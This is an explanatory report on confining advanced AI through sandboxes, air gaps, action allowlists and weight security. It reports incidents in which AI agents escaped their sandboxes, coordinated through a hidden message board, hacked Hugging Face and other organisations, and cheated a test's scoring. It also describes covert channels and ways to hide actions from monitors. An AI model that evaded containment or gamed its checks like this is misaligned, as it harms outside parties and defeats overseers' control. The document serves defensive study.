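# Constrained deployment of advanced AI: secured hardware, restricted actions and the pressure of competitive markets

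## What is constrained deployment of an AI system?

Constrained deployment means using an AI system only on secured computers, only for actions that people have approved in advance, or both. The hardware restrictions cover which machines the system runs on, which building they are in, and how they connect to the outside. The restrictions on actions cover which programs the system can start, which files it can open, and whether it can send a message or spend money. Advocates propose constrained deployment as a way to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI without first having to determine what goals a given system has.

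The same AI model could be deployed with very different limits on what it can do. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable computers can run it. In one deployment, the model might serve 1,000 scientists at a laboratory that develops battery materials. It runs on isolated servers and can take only 20 actions, including searching the laboratory's archive of papers, starting a simulation of an electrolyte, reading the results of a finished test and queuing an experiment for a human technician. In another deployment, a model with identical weights is sold as a general assistant for any task and has 100 million daily users. It browses the web, reads and sends email, and writes and runs code. If a scientist asks the laboratory's copy to email a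 supplier, it can't, because email is not one of its 20 actions, whereas the general assistant can send the email but may send it to the wrong supplier.

The laboratory's servers are secured hardware, meaning computers whose owners restrict and check physical access, network links and software so that neither the AI nor an intruder can change them. Phones already have a modest version of this protection. The online essay Keep The Future Human points out that most modern phones have on-chip features that let them install only approved operating-system software and that make a stolen phone useless to the thief. The laboratory adds an air gap, which means the servers have no network connection to the outside world. It may also run the model in a sandbox, a restricted software environment where a program cannot access the rest of the computer or network.

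An air gap is hard to maintain. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn in *The AGI Containment Problem*, a paper on how to test human-level AI safely, that developers may create unintended connections when working around a technical problem. They add that a program could signal to outside observers by adjusting its computation to alter the computer's radio emissions. This would be a side channel, an unintended way of passing information through a machine's physical behaviour instead of its official connections. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, extend the term to people, since an AI might get past the controls by persuading a member of staff.

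The menu of 20 is the laboratory system's action set, the complete list of what the deployed system is technically able to do. A rule called an allowlist enforces it by blocking everything that isn't listed. Nobody could list the general assistant's actions this way, because a system that can run arbitrary code and visit any website can do most of what a person at a keyboard can. The short menu applies an old principle of computer security called "least privilege", which gives a program only the permissions it needs for its job. Babcock and colleagues thought the principle was a sensible starting point for AI, but judged none of the existing tools quite adequate for the purpose.

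Either half can exist without the other. If a company put an assistant with unrestricted actions on locked-down servers, the weights would be hard to steal, but the assistant could still delete a customer's inbox. If it ran the 20-action menu on ordinary rented machines, the restrictions would last only until someone broke into the machine that enforces them. The halves are not quite symmetrical, because restricting actions depends on the security of the hardware.

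Here, confinement means preventing a running AI system from affecting anything outside the channels it has been given. Older texts call much the same thing "boxing" or "containment". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes confinement from containment. It uses confinement for limits built into the AI's own hardware or software, such as making it an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. Containment also includes whatever the rest of society does to keep an AI from gaining the upper hand.

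### Three dangers

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control among the catastrophes people fear from AI. Constrained deployment addresses three ways such harms could start: a system acts outside its authority, a user misuses it, or a thief copies it.

An AI system can exceed its authority without malice. Babcock and colleagues imagine a highly capable AI whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. An AI that found the same bugs might notice that the surrounding software can record even higher scores, look for a flaw in that software too, and end up running its own code on a server. At every step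 it would be doing what its training rewarded. Both halves of constrained deployment help here, because the sandbox makes the next step harder and the air gap limits how far a successful escape can reach.

The risk of misuse depends on who the users are and how many there are. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a strong model for mass harm if they could. The general assistant would then have about 100 such people among its daily users, while the expected number at the laboratory would be 0.001. The laboratory also knows who all its users are, and none of the 20 actions on its menu scans a network or orders DNA. But if one of those actions is "answer a question in writing",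 a scientist with bad intentions can still ask for a dangerous recipe, memorize it and use it elsewhere.

Against theft the action set gives no protection at all. The thief takes the weights, leaves the menu behind and runs the model on other machines with whatever tools they like. Only the secured hardware stands in the way. (An open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, needs no thief, and its developer has no means of holding other people to any menu.)

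### How it differs from alignment, monitoring and refusals

AI companies use several kinds of safeguard at once, and these are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and containment separately.

Alignment concerns what a system aims at. Barrett and Baum show how it relates to containment in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace the combinations of events that lead to an accident. Their tree covers a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people, which happens only if six conditions all hold: such an AI is possible, someone builds the system that grows into it, containment fails, people's attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. In this model, either perfect containment or perfect alignment is enough to prevent the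 catastrophe.

Monitoring means watching a system and stepping in when something looks wrong. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's new controls halt a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, but software can do a great deal in that time. An allowlist stops forbidden actions before they begin. It also helps with monitoring, because a log with 20 kinds of entry is much easier to read than a record of everything an assistant did on the open web.

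Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A model that usually refuses can still perform the action, and a cleverly worded request or hidden instructions in a web page may get it to do so. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that training in general can make compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. An assistant trained not to send passport numbers to strangers could still email them, but the laboratory's system cannot, however the request is worded, because it has no email tool.

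### Four stages

Constraints can apply at any point in an AI model's life, including the long period before it becomes a finished product.

During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in practice environments, and the developer's software rewards the actions that succeed. A capable model can do damage even at this stage if the environment doesn't fully contain it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

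Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but a dangerous model may do harm during the test. Babcock and colleagues write that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". They are therefore interested in containers that would hold even if the system inside turned out to be much more intelligent than its developers expected.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for practical work, whether or not the public ever gets it. Staff may give such a model wide access to code and computers well before any outside customer can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added evaluations, did further alignment work, tightened monitoring,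 and then restored limited access. Company rules cover internal deployment less fully than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets round oversight.

Release is the last stage. A developer can restrict it by offering the model only to selected users or by withholding some of its abilities, as the battery laboratory does with its 20-action menu. That menu did not constrain the same weights during the months they spent on the developer's training and testing machines, so a developer who constrains only the release leaves the three earlier stages unconstrained.

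### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists studied how to confine programs before there were AI systems that would need confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Lampson described several ways it might do so. The program could write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also use file locks, even with permission only to read. If the operating system prevents two programs from opening a file in conflicting ways, one program can signal a 1 by holding the file open and a 0 by leaving it closed, and an accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the file. With two more files as a handshake,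 one for "bit sent" and one for "bit received", the pair can pass a message of any length. Finally, the program could work the machine harder at some moments than at others, so that another program on the same computer notices the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel.

Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or itself confined, and that the operating system must control what goes into each remaining channel, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. Where that was too burdensome, a customer could accept a limit on the leak. Egress limits apply the same idea by capping how much data may leave a secured computer in a given time. Steven Lipner replied to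 Lampson in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty", as lecture slides from Purdue University summarize his reply.

Lampson's concern was narrower than the present one. He had in mind a dishonest owner whose program leaks data, whereas a capable AI might act on its own account and do things other than leak. But he also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. The same weights can therefore be confined in a battery laboratory and unconfined on 100 million phones, and a stolen copy is also unconfined.

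People were already debating whether an advanced AI could be kept in a box when the philosopher Nick Bostrom included the idea in a broader scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the ways of controlling a very capable system into "capability control", which limits what the system can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, lists his main forms of capability control. Boxing minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses some boundary in a test. Constrained deployment is narrower than capability control, since it includes boxing and some forms of stunting but not incentives. The notes also raise the still-relevant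 concern that an unconstrained AI may overtake the boxed one as soon as another developer is less careful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the commercial reason to expect this: an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed the design closest to constrained deployment. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argued that systems which act approximately rationally will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and become more efficient, because these help with almost any goal. He therefore proposed building "provably safe but limited" systems first. Engineers write a formal model, which is an exact description of the hardware and programming environment, and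 then prove mathematically that the program can never break a stated rule within that model. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the rules he wanted for early systems: run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit self-improvement so that the other rules survive it. As a general fallback, a system should also shut itself down if anything in its environment moves outside tight bounds.

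Omohundro meant these limits to be temporary. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares them to the wooden form that supports a stone arch during construction and is removed once the arch can stand. The limited systems would help to prove the safety of less limited successors.

Omohundro also recognised that the scheme's greatest weakness is that a theorem about a machine applies to a formal model of it, which may differ from the machine itself. A system with a motive to break its constraints will look for those differences. In an example he gave from cryptography, one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one with others) extracted a secret key from another through the processor's instruction cache, although the two were supposed to be separate. He thought neither an external proof nor a system whose own goals favour staying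 within the rules was sufficient alone, so he wanted both.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree treats the failure of containment and the failure of safe goals as separate conditions, but a system with dangerous goals may try to escape, which can make containment more likely to fail. They put no probabilities on either condition. Calculating the chance of both requires the chance that containment fails when the system is trying to get out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a system has dangerous goals, and that containment fails 1 time in 100 with ordinary software inside but 1 time in 2 with a system that is trying to get out. The chance of both failures is then 1 in 20, whereas using the figure for ordinary software would give 1 in 1,000.

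Later designs also use proofs, but apply them to individual actions. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, proposes secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification, for drones and chemical synthesis as well as for computers. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out a version for present-day AI agents. Their agent runs in an isolated environment, the Airlock, and can act outside it only through a fixed set of tools. With each request to use a tool, the agent must submit a proof that the action complies with an agreed contract, for instance that a travel booking keeps total spending under 2,000 euros. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it holds even if the agent is deceptive.

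The guarantee depends on the tool descriptions being accurate. Suppose the booking tool is described as never charging more than the amount requested, but one hotel adds a cleaning fee afterwards. The proof would still be valid, but the family would go over budget. An honest agent would occasionally book such a hotel by accident, while an agent with a reason to overspend would look for one.

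## How well do sealed computers hold a capable AI?

Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock lets an agent act only through approved tools, which helps only if the agent has no other way out. Likewise, if the battery laboratory's model could get from its isolated servers to the open internet, the lack of an email tool in its 20-action menu would hardly matter. During 2026 several developers learned, mostly by accident, how well their own enclosures held.

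An AI can "escape" even if its weights stay where they are. A large model runs on racks of specialised processors and produces text. When the text is a command, such as one to open a file, a separate computer carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next command. A model working in a loop like this is an agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out such commands. An agent has escaped when its commands take effect on a machine outside the sandbox.

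### The layers, from the inside out

Engineers usually put several barriers around an agent, one inside another. The innermost is a process sandbox. A program must request almost everything it needs from the operating system, including files and network connections, and the sandbox permits only requests on an allowlist. The agent's code can still perform calculations, but it can't read files that aren't on the list. All programs on the machine share one operating system, so a flaw there may let a restricted program bypass the list. Babcock and colleagues thought in 2016 that such sandboxes offered significant security, but people were still finding vulnerabilities in them.

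The process runs inside a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. A program that takes over this operating system controls only a simulated computer. To reach the real one, it must still get past the software that runs the simulation, but that software has flaws too. Babcock and colleagues saw a particular problem for AI because it depends on graphics processors, which share memory with the real machine and lack the protections that ordinary processors have.

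The network perimeter surrounds a whole group of computers with firewalls and access rules. It matters most after the inner barriers have failed, because it can block traffic from a machine even when an intruder controls that machine completely. But it can't block traffic that its rules allow. If the computers inside may fetch software through one approved server, anyone who controls that server can cross the perimeter, because the server is connected to both sides.

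An air gap removes the network connection, so there are no network rules to get wrong. Apart from the stray cables and radio signals mentioned earlier, its main limitation is that it doesn't control what happens inside the room. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy point out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that an AI behind an air gap could still falsify its own test results, tamper with the monitoring, or alter the hardware so that something survives until the next test.

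For this reason their list of what a container must do, from the 2016 paper, is mostly about things other than the internet. A container should

- block every unintended channel in or out;
- keep the AI from editing the logs that its developers read;
- include automatic checks that shut the AI down, which it can neither remove nor study in detail;
- allow developers to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result;
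- return the hardware to a pristine state after each test;
- stop tests that run side by side from communicating.

Babcock and colleagues thought that layering existing tools could meet all six. An AI would have to break an inner barrier before it could reach the next one, and alarms in the outer layers would alert the staff in the meantime. In their 2017 paper, they argued against trusting any single layer because every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

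Layers also have to withstand many attempts. Suppose any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through every barrier, and a developer runs 1,200 agents whose chances are independent. The chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If that agent can leave instructions where the other 1,199 will find them, they are very likely to get out too.

### Why operators leave connections in place

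Somebody has to be able to watch a training run, log in to it and stop it, and a computer with no connections can't send an alert. After the July attack, OpenAI reduced the links between its research computers and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depends on outside connections.

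Training creates further demands, because an agent learning to write software has to install other people's software, and one learning to browse needs web pages to visit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained in September that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. Almost every post drew five to ten comments criticising the sandboxes or asking why OpenAI didn't simply unplug the models.

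The commenters had a point, though, because people weaken enclosures to make their work easier. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would be able to use a container only up to a point, after which one of them would break something critical to security to get on with the work. A connection the operator has approved is easier to defend than one improvised by a frustrated engineer, but someone still has to defend it, and OpenAI failed to defend one in July 2026.

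### The attack on Hugging Face

In May, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it didn't intend to release. It had switched off internet access and communication between agents in many of the training environments. But the agents could use a shared server that had internet access so that it could download software packages for them. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, and others came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the server.

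A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next sign of trouble did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July heavy use by the agents knocked the server out. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had found new flaws, regained internet access and set up another message board.

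The tests asked each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to released products to find out what the models could do. None of its models had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

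METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Some agents then gained full control of a research cluster in OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.

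All this effort gained the agents nothing. Most of them had already found the right string by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how they got it. They had concluded that it did after reading about the test online.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributed their behavior to faulty reward functions on a task that OpenAI had directed them to do, and added that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxing. The 198 unsolved tasks fit her explanation fairly well. If agents try to break out mostly when they are stuck, a developer can reduce the attempts by giving them an acceptable way to give up. That would not have made the sandbox more secure, however,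 and an agent with a faulty reward can do as much damage to Hugging Face as a malicious one.

More than one barrier failed in July. OpenAI had left an opening in its own perimeter for a package server, and agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The tests also failed the last of Babcock and colleagues' six requirements, because agents on separate tasks could communicate. An air gap around the whole cluster would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but they could still have exchanged messages through the package server if it had been inside the gap.

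### Tests with the internet within reach

Anthropic also had this problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations had left a way out by mistake, so the models did not have to defeat a well-built enclosure.

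The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In the evaluation, which began on 25 July, agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final string. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The institute also disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs with live internet. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved its model GPT‑5.6 Sol and that the rest came from another laboratory's models.

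The UK AISI test relied on an instruction about where to stop, not on a sealed computer, and in about 8% of runs the instruction failed to stop the model. The test shows how models behave when they are able to go further, which is a reason to want sealed computers.

There have been other cases besides the best-known ones. Since July OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has said that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that this prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

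### The offline world and the escape of 20 September

After July, OpenAI replaced live internet access in the training of its frontier models (its most advanced ones) with a large, indexed collection of stored web pages, which it calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents inside it still have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but the pages they visit come from the stored collection. They may communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet.

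On 20 September a research model got out anyway. It had been asked to work out from some clues who had written a blog post, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model's search tool returned nothing useful and that it tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then found a misconfigured network service that was still passing some traffic to the outside, and used it to question a public chatbot.

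Detection worked far better than it had in July. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and someone had to cancel it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, blocked the route at two independent layers, and decided not to resume training that model.

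*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November in response to the stopping problem. The company's research jobs run on code that many people write and constantly change, so that code is a poor place for a shutdown mechanism. Each job receives an identification number, and whenever the job needs the model to produce more text, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the number is still valid. If a monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing text for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so jobs stop instead of continuing unsupervised.

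The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job, so an attack that nobody notices for eleven days would still run for all eleven. Cutting off the model's output also can't stop a program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors to find out how much its detection had improved. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then used the attack to improve its monitoring of that type of behaviour, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new attack would be.

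### Attacking its own enclosure

Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2016 that developers hold mock escapes, with a human security researcher playing the AI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI ran such an exercise, which security engineers call red-teaming, using AI agents instead of a human. It made isolated copies of its research infrastructure, gave teams of agents the source code and configuration details, and told them to reach an outside server, cross internal boundaries or pass information between environments that should have been separate. The agents processed hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

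Some agents escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws. Others used the few services that OpenAI had left connected for operational reasons, and the company admitted to finding vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave limited forms of internet access. Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged test secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machines shared. This was a covert channel of the type Lampson described in 1973, and cutting the network cable would not have closed it.

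OpenAI repaired what it could, further restricted the connected services and added monitoring for attempts by agents to coordinate. It also contributed fixes to the public projects its sandboxes depend on, including the Linux kernel. The sandboxes around frontier models consist largely of software that other people wrote for other purposes. One of the flaws, for example, was in Brotli, a data compression library that ordinary web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but they did not realise it was a security hole and did not release a new version until 21 October.

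In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that would set off an alarm. Diario TI adds that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, as one would hope if the repairs were working.

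Most of these results come from the company that built the enclosure. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That flaw matters more than most, because the assurance about hidden routes to the internet depends on the monitors seeing what the agents do. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

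OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, and described the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Red-teaming is now part of deciding whether a run may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

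Anthropic took a similar step about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, when it began to restrict its newer models' access to the open internet and turned off live web access for internal evaluations. Neither company has presented the restriction as permanent. OpenAI intends to keep its own until its safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't said what safeguards would be sufficient.

### What containment costs

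Tighter security delayed OpenAI's research. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its research models from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. After the two-week training pause in August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. The August pause and the 11-day pause in September total about 25 days, though they didn't cover exactly the same work. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure machines.

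Security work also took engineers' time. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of the projects in production engineering had stopped for a while so that staff could help secure the company's systems.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot from one job to another. At that rate, a run that needs 1,000 processors to generate its agents' text would need about 200 more to monitor them. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, so the computing power it takes will grow with the number of agents.

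A true air gap would be far more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company that did it alone. His objection is strong for a laboratory where thousands of people constantly change the training environments, but much weaker for the battery laboratory, whose 1,000 scientists are already on site and use a finished model.

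Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by this kind of burden. Light measures, such as ordinary sandboxes and firewalls, add little burden. Medium measures keep costs within the same order of magnitude, and they expected responsible researchers to accept these. Heavy measures include allowing the AI to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, or putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, and a developer that adopted them would fall behind its competitors. By this standard, OpenAI moved from light to medium containment during 2026, since a 20% surcharge and a few weeks of delay are both well within the same order of magnitude. Adler's Iowa example is at least close to heavy.

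The move also suggests that developers had overestimated how hard it would be to do better. People had been telling OpenAI's engineer to unplug the models, and had been told how complicated training is. Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was training its frontier models on a stored copy of the web. The models still needed some real connections, but OpenAI had found that they could do without most of them.

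### How strong could the walls be?

Most of the 2026 incidents show how developers ran their enclosures, but provide little evidence of how well an enclosure could work. UK AISI left internet access on. Anthropic's evaluations had a configuration error, and so did the service that failed at OpenAI in September. Competent people can correct errors like these, although the September one occurred two months into an expensive effort to prevent such errors. The July attack is harder to classify. OpenAI chose to connect a shared server to both sides and has since reversed that choice, but no checklist would have included flaws that nobody had discovered.

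OpenAI's red-teaming is better evidence of what good confinement can do, because the company had already removed the obvious weaknesses and was looking for the rest. It found that a determined attacker with current abilities and inside knowledge could still break through virtual machines and connected services, but that escaping completely without being noticed had become difficult. Both results come from tests with existing models. Babcock and colleagues quote Schneier's law, that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. If a developer tests an enclosure with its strongest existing model and then trains a stronger one inside it, the new model may be better at escaping than any person or model that tested it. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

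A sandbox's clean record can also mislead if the models inside it never tested it very hard. OpenAI wrote that the long-running model it took offline earlier in 2026 often kept trying when it met the limits of a sandbox, whereas previous models had stopped and returned to the user. The sandboxes that held those earlier models might therefore have been no stronger than the ones that failed.

OpenAI now requires a boundary to hold even when an agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. That is a much higher standard than holding against an agent that gives up at the first error message. For most of the industry's history, developers had no models they could use to find out which standard they were meeting.

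The year's escapes did not test the strongest form of confinement. None of the enclosures had an air gap, and nearly all the agents could write and run any code they liked inside the sandbox, which is about the hardest condition under which to confine anything. The battery laboratory's model can't run arbitrary code. It would have to attack its servers through 20 narrow tools, and if it succeeded it would find no network. Escape should be considerably harder, but this rests on general principles of computer security, because no developer has published a trial of such a setup with a frontier model.

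In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the long-running model offline and reporting candidly on it. But he rejected the idea that developers can rely, in the medium or long term, on catching a misaligned model that constantly tries to escape and keeps getting better at it. In his view, patching each problem as it appears leaves the cause in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) accepts at least part of this, concluding from the Hugging Face attack that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. But OpenAI still depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment.

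That dependence has to weaken once the model starts practical work. OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model broader access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This raises the risks, so the company relies more on the model's alignment, on real-time monitoring and on controls over what the model may do with its access.

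## Can secured hardware protect the weights and limit what runs?

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the 20-action menu. The developer also can't monitor the copy or shut it down with systems such as OpenAI's Control Room, which work only on machines the developer controls.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights. The first is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The second is the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief avoids the much larger cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

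A stolen model still has its safety training, at least at first, but a thief may be able to remove it. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish describes how his group at the non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A developer also cannot recall the weights once they have leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

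Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the techniques used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a developer's techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. Weights are easier to protect because they are a single, very large file. However, a rival that learns the techniques still has to pay for its own training run.

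### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) for each class, with each level building on the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
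|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, which staff use through interfaces that are hard to copy from |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware caps on output, confidential computing |
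| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The top levels need more layers because state attackers have stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws within days in July 2026, and IFP, a US think tank, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. A criminal gang with such a model might belong a level higher than RAND placed it in 2024.

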